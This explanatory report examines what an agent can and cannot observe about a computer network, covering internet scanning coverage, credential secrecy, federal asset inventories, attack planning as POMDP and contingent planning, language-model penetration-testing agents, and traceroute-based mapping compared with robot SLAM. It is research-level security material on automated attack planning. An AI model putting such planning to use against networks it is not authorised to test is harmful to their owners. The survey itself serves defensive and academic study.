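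Izhikevich and colleagues found that only 3.0% of HTTP services run on port 80, and only 6.4% of services using TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, run on port 443. Finding 90% of the TLS services would require scanning about 40,000 ports. At 45 minutes a port, ZMap's 2013 set-up would have needed nearly three and a half years.

Censys now scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong, but it takes nine months to scan every port of every IPv4 address once. It scans the busiest ports daily and uses statistical models to predict where other services are. To estimate how much this misses, Durumeric and colleagues scanned a random 0.1% of all combinations of address and port in August 2024. They estimate that Censys finds 98% of services on the ten busiest ports and 97% on the busiest hundred, but only 62% across all ports. Services that don't respond to scans are missing from both the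 sample and Censys's data.

Once a port responds, the agent still has to work out what is behind it. Izhikevich and colleagues tested 37 ports, each assigned a type of service. Depending on the port, 14 to 96% of the hosts that replied never completed the expected exchange. Some were behind a firewall, and others ran a different service. The researchers' tool could identify 99% of the recognisable unexpected services within five attempts, so it takes little effort to identify a service that uses a known protocol and responds.

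Careless identification can greatly inflate a count of devices. Shodan, a rival of Censys, looked for the industrial control software CODESYS by searching the replies on one port for the words "operating" and "system". It reported about 216,000 devices, of which about 2,600 were genuine. Censys requires a complete exchange in the software's own protocol, and about 2,500 of the 2,700 devices it reported were genuine. These figures come from a paper by Censys's own staff, though by their count Shodan found slightly more genuine devices.

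An observer who correctly identifies a web server may still miss most of what it offers. According to the same paper, most web services respond only to requests that include their name, so an observer who has just the server's address might not find the websites on it.

Many settings never affect a reply to an outsider. *BOD 23-01*, a directive from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), orders other federal agencies to keep better track of their machines. Its guidance says that seeing everything about a host's applications and configuration typically requires privileged access, meaning an account with wide powers over the machine.

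### Credentials

A credential is like the key to a lock. An agent without it can guess, but a failed guess reveals very little. If a service requires a random six-digit code, one wrong guess raises the probability of each remaining code from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 999,999. The reply doesn't show whether the guess was close, whereas a worn mechanical lock may move slightly when one part of the combination is right.

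Guessing passwords can also trigger defences that hide the host from the agent. Wan and colleagues traced much of the poor coverage of SSH to such defences, even though the scanners weren't guessing passwords. OpenSSH, a widely used remote-login program, may start dropping connections at random after several clients have connected without logging in. Some large providers, most prominently Alibaba, detect and block machines that scan for SSH.

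As with IPv6 addresses, people's habits greatly narrow the search for a password. If people reuse passwords or keep the factory default, an agent can start with a strong belief about what the password is. It has no such starting point for a long random key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take around 10¹⁹ years.

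Better observation doesn't help much with cryptographic secrets. A locksmith with the right instruments can examine the pins inside a lock and make a key to fit, but with well-designed encryption, an outsider can know the whole method and record every message and still be unable to work out the key. Examining the messages more closely reveals nothing further, because the outsider already has complete copies of them.

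In public-key cryptography, a server publishes one key and keeps a related private key secret. In common systems such as RSA, the public key determines the private one, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner with unlimited computing power would know the private key as soon as it read the public key. The private key stays secret in practice because calculating it would take far too long, but it isn't hidden under the strict definition of partial observability.

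It's hard to think of an everyday physical equivalent. It would be something like a photograph from which you could work out the exact contents of a closed cupboard, but only by studying it for longer than the age of the universe.

This kind of secrecy lasts only until someone has a fast enough way to break it. Mathematicians have found shortcuts for breaking some older schemes, which made secrets readable without any change to the networks that used them. Faulty software can also leak a key. Durumeric and colleagues mention that researchers have used Censys data to recover RSA private keys. A server also has to store its key to use it, so someone with enough access to the server may be able to read the key.

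Secrets can also hide services. Izhikevich and colleagues found some that don't complete even the opening exchange unless the caller already has an agreed secret. To a caller without it, such a service looks much like a port where nothing recognisable is running.

### Running processes

A process is a running program. The nearest physical counterpart is current activity, such as people moving about in the next room. From outside the host, an agent can detect only the processes that send or answer network messages, much as someone listening through a wall hears only the people who make enough noise. It can't detect a backup program that only copies files from one disk to another. Someone on the host can list the processes with one command, and the main source of error is that the list starts to go out of date as soon as it appears.

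Internet scans give some idea of how quickly observations age. In 2013, Durumeric and colleagues found that the share of addresses that responded varied by about ±3.1% with the time of day. In September 2024, Censys's researchers started 100 test machines on Google's cloud, a few at a time, and measured how long scanners took to find the services on them. Censys took 12.3 hours on average and Shodan took 76.5. Both would often miss a service that ran for only an hour.

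Deciding when a service has stopped is just as hard. Censys checks known services at least daily. If one doesn't respond, Censys tries from its other locations over the next day, and removes the service if it still hasn't responded after 72 hours. Removing services sooner would drop some that had only a brief fault, while waiting longer would leave dead ones in the records. Durumeric and colleagues found that 92% of the services listed by Censys were still there when they checked, compared with 10% for ZoomEye, another search engine. Some of ZoomEye's records were more than three years old.

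A host that stops replying may still be active. Izhikevich and colleagues found hosts that answered a first probe but not a second. When the researchers tried again on one port from an address they had not used before, 70% of the silent hosts replied, which showed that most had been ignoring the earlier address.

### What a login makes visible

A person or program with an administrator's account can query a host for its files, installed software, settings and running processes, and usually gets the results within seconds. The guidance for CISA's directive defines privileged credentials partly by whether they are sufficient to "enumerate system configurations and software components across an entire asset".

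In the POMDP, such access affects the observation function O. For example, a command to list a folder returns the folder's contents only with permission, and otherwise returns an error.

A computer has to keep records of its own files and processes in order to manage them, so a usable description of them already exists. The main difficulty is getting permission to read it. Physical machines rarely keep such records. Opening a car's bonnet reveals the engine, but the wear inside a bearing remains hidden until someone takes the engine apart.

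Topology can also be read directly in some networks. SecurityWeek quotes CISA's list of ways to discover machines, which includes querying the management system when the infrastructure is "software defined". In such a cloud network, the connections between virtual machines exist as settings, so someone with the right account can look up the layout, as if a building's walls were entries in a file.

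Access to one host can help reveal others, but it doesn't give access to them. According to Gont and Chown, a host's own records can contain the addresses of its neighbours, and other addresses may appear in its settings and logs. Even the host's administrator can't read some things, such as a key that a separate security chip does not release. The information obtained from a host may also be unreliable, because an intruder may have altered the host.

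### What the owners don't know

An owner can arrange administrative access to every machine on a network, but has to know that a machine exists before logging in to it. US federal agencies have had trouble for years finding out which machines they have. Kevin Cox, who then managed a Department of Homeland Security programme for monitoring their networks, told MeriTalk that the number of known assets rose by 75% once automated tools were in place. If the earlier counts included only machines that existed, they had missed about three in every seven of the machines found.

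Automated inventories also contain errors. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found that one agency's tools had given at least two identifiers to about 40% of its hardware. An inventory can list some machines twice and still leave out others. FedScoop reported that the Department of Homeland Security's dashboard held less than half of the required data on network assets as of March 2020.

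CISA (2022) announced BOD 23-01 in response to this sort of problem and told agencies to account better for what was on their networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine, from April 2023 agencies had to search automatically for machines every seven days, covering at least all their IPv4 addresses, and start checking the machines they found for weaknesses every 14 days. The directive only requires agencies to "initiate" these checks because a check may not finish within 14 days in a large organisation, but they must still start the next one on time. According to CISA's guidance, trying every address is feasible only on smaller IPv4 networks, and a machine can drop out of the management system through inactivity and have to be discovered again.

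The problem persisted after the directive, and in June 2025 GAO was still recommending that CISA deal with poor data quality in the monitoring programme and update its guidance on cloud assets. CyberScoop reported that 21 of the 23 agencies surveyed had not fully implemented the programme's network-security capabilities. One of its interviewees said some agencies couldn't identify and monitor all the hardware even on their own premises.

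CISA issued two more directives in 2026. The February directive set deadlines over the next 24 months for agencies to list, report and retire devices at the edge of their networks that no longer receive security updates, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices*. In an accompanying fact sheet, *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), CISA again advises organisations to keep track of every device. In June, CISA (2026) told agencies to identify and tag all assets they manage or expose to the public, and to confirm their exposed addresses and domain names every quarter.

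Orders like these are evidence that CISA didn't trust agencies' inventories, but they don't measure how many machines are unknown. Cox's 75% figure comes closest to a measurement, and it predates all of these directives.

Large companies seem to have similar trouble. Durumeric and colleagues describe customers with dozens of cloud providers and hundreds of thousands of machines and services exposed to the internet, who struggle to tell when a new machine or service appears or which department owns it. Censys sells a remedy, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious. In October 2024 it also found control screens for the water systems of 268 US towns and cities that anyone on the internet could operate without logging in. The Environmental Protection Agency and the utilities then took more than 97% of them offline.

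Homeowners rarely lose count of their rooms, but network administrators can lose track of their machines, because an employee can create a new host with one command and without bringing in any equipment. An intruder may therefore find a machine that isn't in the administrator's inventory.

### The five kinds side by side

| Hidden state | Nearest physical counterpart | What reveals it | Vantage point | Cost | Typical error |
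|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which hosts exist | An occluded object | A probe to each address | Anywhere for public IPv4; the same subnet makes IPv6 much easier | Under 45 minutes for one port across IPv4 in 2013; about 418,000 years for one IPv6 subnet without patterns | One vantage point misses 1.5 to 8.4% of web hosts and 8.3 to 18.2% of SSH hosts |
| How hosts connect | A closed room | Route tracing, or routers' own tables | Outside for single paths; a login for tables | Low for each path; a full map needs access in many places | A blocked path looks like a dead one |
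| Software and settings | The inside of a machine | An exchange with each service, or a listing by an administrator | Outside for public services; a login for most settings | Nine months for every IPv4 port; seconds after login | Censys misses about 38% of public services |
| Credentials | A lock and its key | A login attempt, or reading the place where the secret is stored | Anywhere that can reach the login; privileged access to read a stored secret | Small for a factory password; about 10¹⁹ years for a random 128-bit key at a trillion guesses a second | A wrong guess rules out only itself |
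| Running processes | Current activity | A process list, or network traffic | Inside the host for the full list | Seconds after login | The list soon goes out of date |

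## How can a program plan when it does not know a network's configuration?

Probing a network takes time and may raise an alarm, so an agent has to decide which facts are worth finding out before it acts. The first automated attack planners left this decision out and needed a complete description of the network before they could start.

### Planning from a complete description

Researchers first studied attacks with attack graphs, which show every stage an attack could reach and the steps between stages. These graphs grow exponentially with the number of machines and actions. *Attack Planning in the Real World* (Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte, 2013) cites a 2005 review which found that most methods could handle only networks of fewer than 20 hosts.

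Their own method, first presented in 2010, used classical planning. A classical planner receives a complete starting state, a goal and a list of actions with preconditions and effects. One such action is an *exploit*, which uses a software flaw to gain control of a machine. Its preconditions might be a foothold that can reach the target and a certain operating system on the target, and its effect is control of the target. The planner looks for a chain of actions that leads to the goal, without drawing the whole graph. It planned an attack on a simulated network of 480 machines in 25 seconds. Core Security, the company where all three researchers worked, used the method in a commercial product.

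The planner took the hosts, operating systems, open ports and services from completed scans, so *Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) classes this kind of planning as white-box testing. Lucangeli Obes and colleagues named incomplete knowledge as the main open question. One idea they suggested was to guess a detail, such as that a host ran Windows, plan on that basis, and use the result of the attempt to check the guess.

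Scanning everything in advance takes time and creates a lot of traffic, and it still leaves gaps. Core Security's tool filled the gaps by treating the most plausible configuration as the true one. *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) added a probability of success for each exploit. Its planner could allow for failure, but it couldn't use one exploit's failure to revise its estimate of another's chances.

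### Putting the uncertainty in the state

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann argued in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?* (2013, first presented in 2011) that an exploit's success depends on the target's hidden configuration, not on chance. They therefore modelled penetration testing as a POMDP and put nearly all the uncertainty into the initial belief. Even a company testing its own network has this uncertainty, because users change the software on their machines between tests.

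One of their examples has a single machine with eight equally likely configurations. A check that identifies the operating system family leaves four possible configurations, a scan that finds a certain port open leaves six, and an exploit that fails leaves seven, because it rules out only the configuration in which it would have worked. In each case, the remaining configurations are equally likely. The exploit is a poor way to gather information, but unlike the check and the scan, it has a chance of reaching the goal.

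Because scans and exploits are both actions in the POMDP, the planner can weigh one against the other. In another example, it has four exploits, two of which use the same port. Its best policy is to check that port first. If the port is open, the planner tries the exploit for the most likely operating system without first checking which one is running, because the information isn't worth the extra scan. The older method would have finished all its scans before trying any exploit.

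### What one failure reveals

In *POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (2013, first published in 2012), Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann describe a small case in which two exploits can fail for the same hidden reason. The attacker controls one machine and wants to control another. Exploit A works against a vulnerable version of program A, and exploit B against a vulnerable version of program B. Both fail if a protection setting on the target is switched on, and the attacker can't find out by scanning whether it is.

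Programs A and B may each be absent, present in a safe version or present in a vulnerable version, and the protection may be on or off. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 configurations. Two more states, one for control of the machine and one for the end of the attempt, bring the total to 20. The planner has five actions: try exploit A, try exploit B, scan for program A, scan for program B, or stop. Gaining control gives a reward of 100, each scan or exploit gives −10, and stopping gives 0.

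Suppose a scan has shown that program A is present. Exploit B then has about a 20% chance of working, so its expected value is

0.20 × 100 − 10 = +10

If the planner has already tried exploit A and failed, the chance that B will work falls to about 5%:

0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5

Stopping is worth 0, so the planner stops.

The paper gives only these totals, but some simple figures reproduce them. Suppose the protection is on with probability 0.75, and each program is vulnerable with probability 0.8, independently of the other. Then:

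- B works with probability 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20.
- A fails with probability 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.80.
- A fails and B would work with probability 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04.
- After A has failed, B works with probability 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 0.05.
- After A has failed, the protection is on with probability 0.75 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.94.

The failure raises the probability that the protection is on from 75% to 94%, although the planner never observes the setting. Similarly, someone who flicks a switch in a dark house and gets no light may suspect a power cut and not try the next switch.

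With the same figures, a planner that gives each exploit a separate probability of success would still give B a 20% chance of working after A failed. It would calculate average earnings of 10 from trying A, plus 0.8 × 10 from trying B whenever A failed, for a total of 18. It would actually earn an average of 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = 6, less than the 10 it would earn by stopping after A.

The reply to exploit A may show only that it failed. To learn anything about exploit B from that failure, an agent has to know what could have caused it and how likely each cause was.

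### Too many possible networks

With more machines, the number of states quickly becomes unmanageable. If each machine can be in c conditions, m machines have cᵐ combinations. Ten machines like the one in the example would have 19¹⁰, or about 6 trillion.

In their 2011 experiments, Sarraute and colleagues allowed each machine only three conditions. Eight machines still produced 6,562 states (3⁸ combinations plus one final state), and the solver ran out of memory while reading the 71-megabyte file that described them. This was partly because the file format listed every state separately. The researchers noted in 2012 that a more compact description was possible, but they had not tried it.

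Planning time also depended on how long ago the last test had been. Soon after a test, little has changed. After a very long time, most programs have probably reached their latest version, so the configuration is again fairly certain. The solver was slowest between these extremes, when the belief about the configuration was most spread out.

The 2012 paper avoids the growth in states by dividing the problem into four levels:

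1. Split the network wherever every route to one part passes through a single subnetwork. Work out the value of the farthest parts first, and add it to the reward for reaching the subnetwork that leads to them.
2. Within each part, compare the routes to every valuable subnetwork and keep the best.
3. Within each subnetwork, consider every machine as the first target. Once the attacker controls it, the firewall no longer protects the others.
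4. For each single machine, solve a POMDP like the 20-state example, and store the answer in case the same problem comes up again.

Level 1 loses no accuracy. Levels 2 and 3 can underestimate an attack's value but never overestimate it. For example, level 3 commits to one machine as the way in, when it might be better to try an easy exploit on every machine before trying anything harder.

With about 100 machines and 100 exploits, this method always took less than 37 seconds. Sarraute and colleagues compared its plans with those from a single POMDP for the whole network, in cases of up to six machines, which were small enough to solve both ways. The method's plans were worse by 1.96% on average and by 14.1% at most, but the average loss rose with the number of machines, reaching 4.37% at six. Nobody could measure the loss for 100 machines without an exact solution to compare against.

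The comparison also couldn't show what an attacker loses by treating machines separately, because the initial belief assumed that each machine's updates were independent of the others'. The 2011 paper acknowledges that when machines share a template, a failed exploit on one gives information about the others. A planner that solves each machine's POMDP separately can't use that information.

### What the model takes as given

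The model assumes that the topology and firewall rules are known. Sarraute and colleagues reason that these change rarely and that a company can easily keep track of them. This assumption suits a company testing its own network, although US agencies' trouble listing their own machines suggests that an owner's records can also be wrong. An outside intruder would not have those records. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026), which presents an automated testing agent built on a language model, instead treats topology, open ports and firewall rules as partly hidden.

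The model has no action for obtaining a password. The 2012 paper suggests representing a stored password as an unfiltered connection from the machine that holds it to the machines it gives access to. But the planner would then have the location of every stored password in advance, which an intruder would normally have to discover.

The assumption that outcomes are deterministic is easier to defend. Hoffmann (2015), in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, considers it benign, although he notes that some exploits depend on which processes are running at the time. The internet scans of Wan and colleagues partly support him. Repeating a failed probe immediately seldom helped, but the same probe might succeed a few hours later.

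The weakest part of the model is the initial belief. Sarraute and colleagues assume that the last test revealed every machine's configuration perfectly. They give each installed program a fixed daily probability of changing to another version, and calculate which versions are likely after a given number of days. For the 2011 experiments, they estimated the daily probabilities by hand. The 2012 model also rules out combinations of programs that wouldn't run together.

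In the one-machine example, a different estimate of how often protection gets switched on can reverse the planner's decision. Suppose the protection was off at the last test, 30 days ago, and stays on once someone switches it on. If the chance of that happening is 4.5% a day, the protection is still off with probability 0.955³⁰, or about 0.25, as in the calculation above. If the chance is 2% a day, the probability is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. Exploit B then has a 15% chance of working after A has failed, and an expected value of about +5, so the planner would carry on rather than stop.

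### Hoffmann's nine models

Hoffmann's 2015 paper classifies planning models by where the uncertainty lies and what the actions can do. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a partially observable MDP (POMDP) in which the agent can observe the whole state.

| Where the uncertainty is | Every action is a hop from one machine to another | Actions gain things that the attacker never loses | Actions can have any effect |
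|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Shortest path through a graph | Classical planning without losses | Classical planning |
| In the results of actions | Canadian Hacker Problem | Attack-asset MDP | General MDP |
| In the hidden state | Partially observable Canadian Hacker Problem | Attack-asset POMDP | General POMDP |

The 2010 planner belongs in the top left cell. With one target machine, its problem is equivalent to finding the shortest route on a map, where the exploits are the roads. The 2012 model belongs in the bottom right cell because a failed exploit can crash the target and leave the attacker worse off.

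Hoffmann named the Canadian Hacker Problem after the Canadian Traveller Problem, in which a driver has to cross a map where some roads may be blocked. The driver finds out whether a road is open on reaching the start of it, whereas the hacker has to attempt an exploit to find out whether it works. A driver who meets a blocked road may also have to go back and take another. The hacker still wastes effort on dead ends but doesn't have to go back, because the hacker keeps control of every machine gained so far and can continue from any of them.

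The middle row's approach is much easier to compute than the bottom row's, and companies already collect the figures it needs, such as how often each exploit has worked on similar machines. But as in the one-machine example, this kind of planner doesn't use the result of one exploit to update the chances that another will work. It may also keep repeating an exploit that will never work, so Hoffmann allows each exploit only once on each target.

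He recommends continuing to assume that the topology is known, because probabilities over whole network layouts would be too hard to specify and reason about. He also suggests that standard scans could provide the initial belief about each machine, but says how to obtain it is "still wide open".

### Planning without probabilities

In *Simulated Penetration Testing as Contingent Planning* (2018), Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues object that it is unclear how to obtain these probabilities reliably. They call the 2012 model of software updates crude, although Hoffmann co-wrote both papers. They also object to the rewards, because people find it very hard to quantify how much different machines matter, and the numbers chosen can change the plan in unpredictable ways.

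Contingent planning uses a set of possible configurations instead of a probability distribution over them. For example, the set may include two possible operating systems for a host without specifying which is likelier. Each observation removes the configurations that contradict it. The finished plan is a tree that branches according to what the attacker observes.

Contingent plans normally have to reach the goal in every possible configuration, which is impossible here because some networks have no route to the target. Shmaryahu and colleagues therefore let the planner give up, but only when it can prove that no remaining configuration contains a route.

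In the one-machine example, a contingent planner would still try exploit B after exploit A failed, because the protection might be off and only program B vulnerable. It would do so even if the chance of this were one in a million. That makes the planner useful to an owner who wants to know everything an intruder could reach, but less useful for predicting what an intruder with limited time would try.

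The researchers tested the planner on data from the networks of two organisations. They had scanned these networks with Nessus, a program that looks for known weaknesses, and kept only hosts with serious ones, which left 35 hosts in one network and 95 in the other. They estimated that a POMDP for the smaller network would have about 2⁸⁷⁵⁰ states, but the contingent planner finished in 116 seconds.

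However, an earlier workshop version, *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, reports the same time and explains that the planner skipped every branch in which a probe would have returned a false answer about the real network. The plan therefore branched only on whether exploits worked, so it covered far fewer cases than would be expected from the number of states.

The researchers also took small samples of two or three machines each, and a POMDP solver could handle five of these samples. In those five, the contingent plans' expected reward was between 80 and 93% of the POMDP's. In the largest of the five, the contingent planner took 0.19 seconds and the POMDP solver nearly an hour. The contingent plans did this well in large part because the planner followed a rule of thumb, which was to take the shortest path to the target and treat every untested connection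 as open. When the planner chose at random instead, its expected reward was 60 in one sample, compared with the POMDP's 291, and below zero in the other four. The researchers had to invent the rewards for this comparison, and they call these rewards the weakest part of their modelling.

Contingent planning doesn't fully solve the problem of the initial belief either, because someone still has to list the possible configurations. If the true one isn't on the list, the plan has no branch for it. In these tests, the researchers made the list by adding false options to the true ones that Nessus had found, so it always included the true configuration. Policies that a program learns by trial and error, such as those of Simon and colleagues, don't need a list or explicit probabilities, but they depend on the mixture of networks that the training simulator generates.

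### Adding a language model

Language models may be able to supply some of the knowledge these planners lack. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) reject POMDPs because they don't scale and the probabilities are hard to obtain. Their system, CheckMate, uses classical planning instead, but doesn't require a complete description of the network at the start. Language-model agents carry out each step and turn the results into facts the planner can use. They also revise the planner's predictions of what its actions will do.

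On a benchmark of 120 deliberately vulnerable software environments, CheckMate improved the success rate by more than 20% over Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and cut time and cost by more than half. However, its planner works from a list of facts rather than a probability distribution, so it cannot directly record that a protection setting is more likely after an exploit fails.

In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) keep the probabilities and use the language model only to choose actions. A separate program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule and shows them to the model in place of the history. They tested this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on a standard puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening scores −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door scores +10, and opening the other scores −100. After one sound,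 opening the door that seems safe has an expected score of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two matching sounds, the probability that this door is safe reaches 0.97, and the expected score rises to about +6.7.

With the exact belief, GPT-4o listened 1.45 times on average and chose the safe door in 38 of 40 games. When it had only the latest observation, or its own written summary of its beliefs, it opened a door immediately and chose the safe one in 32. The size of the gain is uncertain because a repeat with the exact belief and the same settings succeeded in only 21 of 25 games.

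Giving GPT-4o the exact belief made no clear difference in a simulated attack with 64 states. Its average return was −2.80 with the exact belief, 7.87 with its own summary and −5.40 with only the latest observation, and the margins of error overlapped heavily. The simulation chose at random whether each of its six targets was vulnerable, independently of the others, so a failure on one target gave no information about the rest. The test therefore lacked the kind of shared cause that made tracking beliefs worthwhile in the 20-state example.

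## Does mapping a network from probes resemble exploring a physical space?

The planning programs of Sarraute, Hoffmann and their colleagues start with a known network topology, but an outsider has to work it out. Like a robot mapping an unfamiliar building, the outsider has to build a map from partial views, decide whether something has been seen before, and choose where to look next. But a robot has to travel to see more of the building and can lose track of its own position, while a program can probe distant machines without moving and can look up its own address.

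### How a robot maps a building

Roboticists call the basic problem of exploring a physical space *simultaneous localisation and mapping*, or SLAM. The 2016 survey *Past, Present, and Future of Simultaneous Localization And Mapping* defines it as building a model of the environment while estimating the state of the robot moving through it. The two tasks depend on each other because the robot needs a map to work out where it is, and must know its location to extend that map.

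A typical system repeats three steps:

1. The robot moves and estimates its new *pose* (its position and heading), for example from how far its wheels have turned.
2. It scans its surroundings with a camera or laser and compares the result with the map so far.
3. It adjusts the pose to fit whatever it recognises, and adds the new parts to the map.

Small errors remain after each round, and they accumulate. A robot whose heading is wrong by one degree will be about 1.7 metres off to one side after driving 100 metres. If it drives all the way around a rectangular corridor, its map may show the end of the corridor running beside the beginning instead of joining it.

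*Loop closure* corrects this. When the robot recognises that it has returned to a place already on the map, the system spreads the accumulated error over the whole loop so that the two ends meet. *The Revisiting Problem in Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Tsintotas, Bampis and Gasteratos, 2022) surveys methods that recognise places from appearance alone, by matching the current camera image with earlier ones. A false match can ruin the map. If two floors of an office have identical corridors, a system that mistakes one for the other will map both floors as one.

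The robot also has to decide where to go next. A standard approach is to head for the *frontier*, the boundary between the observed and unobserved parts of the map. *Grid Cell-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall for Efficient Map Building* (2023) traces this approach to a 1997 paper by Yamauchi. *Lighthouses and Global Graph Stabilization* (2023) breaks the choice into listing the possible destinations, estimating how useful each would be, and picking one. The simplest rule is to pick the nearest. Such rules can compete with much more sophisticated ones, although the system has to store and search the whole map.

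A robot that always heads for the frontier may rarely close a loop, so its pose error keeps growing. The system in *3D Active Metric-Semantic SLAM* (2023) therefore plans paths that balance exploring new areas against revisiting familiar ones. Some recent systems also predict what lies beyond the frontier, though *Dream-SLAM* (2026) describes earlier systems' predictions as unrealistic.

### How an observer traces a path

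Traceroute uses a counter in each message that every router reduces by one. When the counter reaches zero, the router discards the message and normally returns an error that contains one of the router's addresses. Traceroute sends its first probe with the counter at 1, the next at 2, and so on until a probe reaches the destination. The addresses, in order, form the path.

Each address in the result comes from a separate probe sent from the starting point, though together they look like the record of a single walk. It's as if you mapped a building by sending in people one at a time, each told to go one door further than the last and phone back. If the corridor forks, they may not all go the same way.

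Network paths often fork because many routers spread their traffic over several routes. According to the website of Paris Traceroute, an improved version of traceroute, a router may choose the route separately for each packet (a single message), each destination or each *flow*. A flow is a set of packets with the same values in certain header fields, such as addresses and port numbers. The original traceroute changed one of these fields with each probe so that it could match replies to probes. A router that chose routes by flow could therefore send each probe a different way.

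Suppose the path forks at router L into L–A–C–E and L–B–D–E. If the second probe goes through A and the third goes through B, the trace will show A followed by D, although no link connects them. If the branches differ in length, as in L–A–E and L–B–C–E, the third probe can reach E by the short branch and the fourth by the long one. E then appears twice in a row, as if it were linked to itself.

*Detection, Understanding, and Prevention of Traceroute Measurement Artifacts* (Viger, Augustin and colleagues, 2009) describes such loops, along with longer cycles and diamond-shaped branchings, as arising in nearly all traceroute measurements. Paris traceroute keeps the relevant header fields constant, so every probe in a trace belongs to one flow. This prevents the false links caused by routing by flow, but not those caused by routers that choose a path separately for each packet. The real forks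 also remain, and *Measuring Multipath Routing in the Internet* (Augustin, Friedman and Teixeira, 2011) concluded that the traditional idea of a single path between two hosts no longer holds.

Some routers never appear in a trace. *Martians Among Us* (2025) notes that routers may ignore a trace's probes or limit how often they reply, and that a trace shows only the outward path, although replies commonly return by a different one. Providers also send traffic through tunnels, which can make a chain of routers look like a single link. A passenger in a windowless lift similarly knows which floors the lift connects but not what is on the floors between. *The Effect of the Network in Cutting Carbon for Geo-shifted Workloads* (2025) reports that traces run inside Google's cloud showed no routers between source and destination. On routes between Google's cloud and Amazon's, it reports that less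 than 1% of MPLS tunnels, a common type, could be revealed.

CAIDA, a research group in San Diego, combines traces from many places into a map of the internet's routers. The March 2026 edition of its *Macroscopic Internet Topology Data Kit (ITDK)* (2026) used two weeks of IPv4 traces from 369 monitors in 71 countries. Where a router did not reply, the map has a placeholder address. Where the traces revealed the address at only one end of a link, CAIDA assumes the other end has an address from the same block, much as a robot might assume a wall continues behind a cupboard. CAIDA (2026) reports that its second map of 2025 was the first to include detection of MPLS tunnels.

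### Recognising the same thing twice

A router has at least two connections to other machines, and one in the core of the internet commonly has 10 to 30. Each connection has its own address, but a router's reply to a trace gives only one of them. If two traces pass through the same router and return different addresses, a map that treats each address as a separate router will show two. *Alias resolution* is the task of deciding which addresses belong to the same router.

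Like loop closure, it decides whether two sightings are of one thing. But the rooms a robot visits usually have no unique labels, so two different rooms can look the same. Public internet addresses are unique labels, but one router can have several. (Private addresses are closer to the robot's problem, since millions of home networks use the same ones.)

Places without labels can be impossible to map. In a ring of identical rooms, each with two identical doors, a robot that can't measure distance or direction could walk around forever without learning whether there are three rooms or three hundred. Dudek, Jenkin and colleagues (1988), in *Robotic exploration as graph construction*, showed that mapping without distances is unsolvable in general, but becomes solvable if the robot has markers that it can put down and pick up. In the ring, it could leave a marker in one room and count rooms until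 it found the marker again. Wang, Jenkin and Dymond (2016), in *Exploring Topological Worlds with Minimal Information*, note that a single movable marker is enough to map any such world. Players of *Colossal Cave Adventure* also use markers to map its maze.

Even without markers, robots can sometimes tell similar places apart by comparing their surroundings. Many rooms may have three doors, but perhaps only one of them lies between a room with two doors and a room with five. Dudek et al., in *Using Local Information in a Non-Local Way for Mapping Graph-like Worlds*, use groups of neighbouring places to make such distinctions.

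The main method of alias resolution works rather like leaving a marker. *Third Time's Not a Charm* (Albakour, Gasser and colleagues, 2021) explains that many routers use one counter, shared by all their connections, to number the packets they send. An observer probes addresses X and Y in turn. If the successive replies are numbered 1,000, 1,004, 1,009 and 1,013, then X and Y probably share a counter and so belong to one router. Each reply from X advances the counter, which changes the number the observer later reads from Y.

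But the router's other traffic also advances the counter, which has only 65,536 values, so a router that sends 10,000 numbered packets a second will cycle through them all in less than seven seconds. Readings taken too far apart can produce false matches and miss real ones. *Multilevel MDA-Lite Paris Traceroute* (2018) mentions routers that keep a separate counter for each flow, which can make one router look like two, and addresses that return the same number every time. Its test therefore has three possible results: same router, different routers, or undecided.

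*Internet-Scale IPv4 Alias Resolution With MIDAR* (Keys, Hyun and colleagues, 2013) extended the counter method to millions of addresses. CAIDA uses the paper's tool, MIDAR, because its matches are very rarely false, but it can't match addresses on routers that don't use a shared counter.

Another method, *APPLE*, is closer to how a robot uses geometry. It compares the lengths of the reply paths from two addresses to many vantage points, since two addresses on one router should be about equally far from each one. Its developers found no false matches when they checked the results against the router settings of two research networks. Adding APPLE to existing methods more than doubled the number of address pairs matched in IPv4 and multiplied it nearly twelvefold in IPv6.

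Mistakes in alias resolution resemble those in loop closure. A false match gives one router the links of two and adds routes to the map that don't exist, just as a false loop closure joins two separate corridors on a robot's map. A missed match splits a well-connected router into several with few links each, while a missed loop closure makes one corridor appear twice.

### Inferring what happens inside from the edges

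*Network tomography* infers what happens inside a network from measurements at its edges, much as a CT scanner uses X-rays that have passed through a body. It doesn't need replies from routers, and *Network Tomography* (2007) gives this independence from the equipment inside as the method's key advantage.

Suppose a sender reaches two receivers by a path that forks partway. The shared link before the fork delivers 90% of packets, and each private link after it delivers 95%. The sender transmits each packet once, and the network copies it at the fork. The observer can't see the fork, but the receivers report which packets arrived:

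- Receiver 1 gets 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the packets.
- Receiver 2 also gets 85.5%.
- Both receivers get 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81.2% of the packets.

If the two paths had nothing in common, both receivers would get only 0.855 × 0.855 = 73.1% of the packets. The real figure is higher because the receivers tend to succeed and fail together: whenever the shared link loses a packet, neither of them gets it. Dividing the first number by the second recovers the shared link's delivery rate:

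0.855 × 0.855 ÷ 0.812 = 0.90

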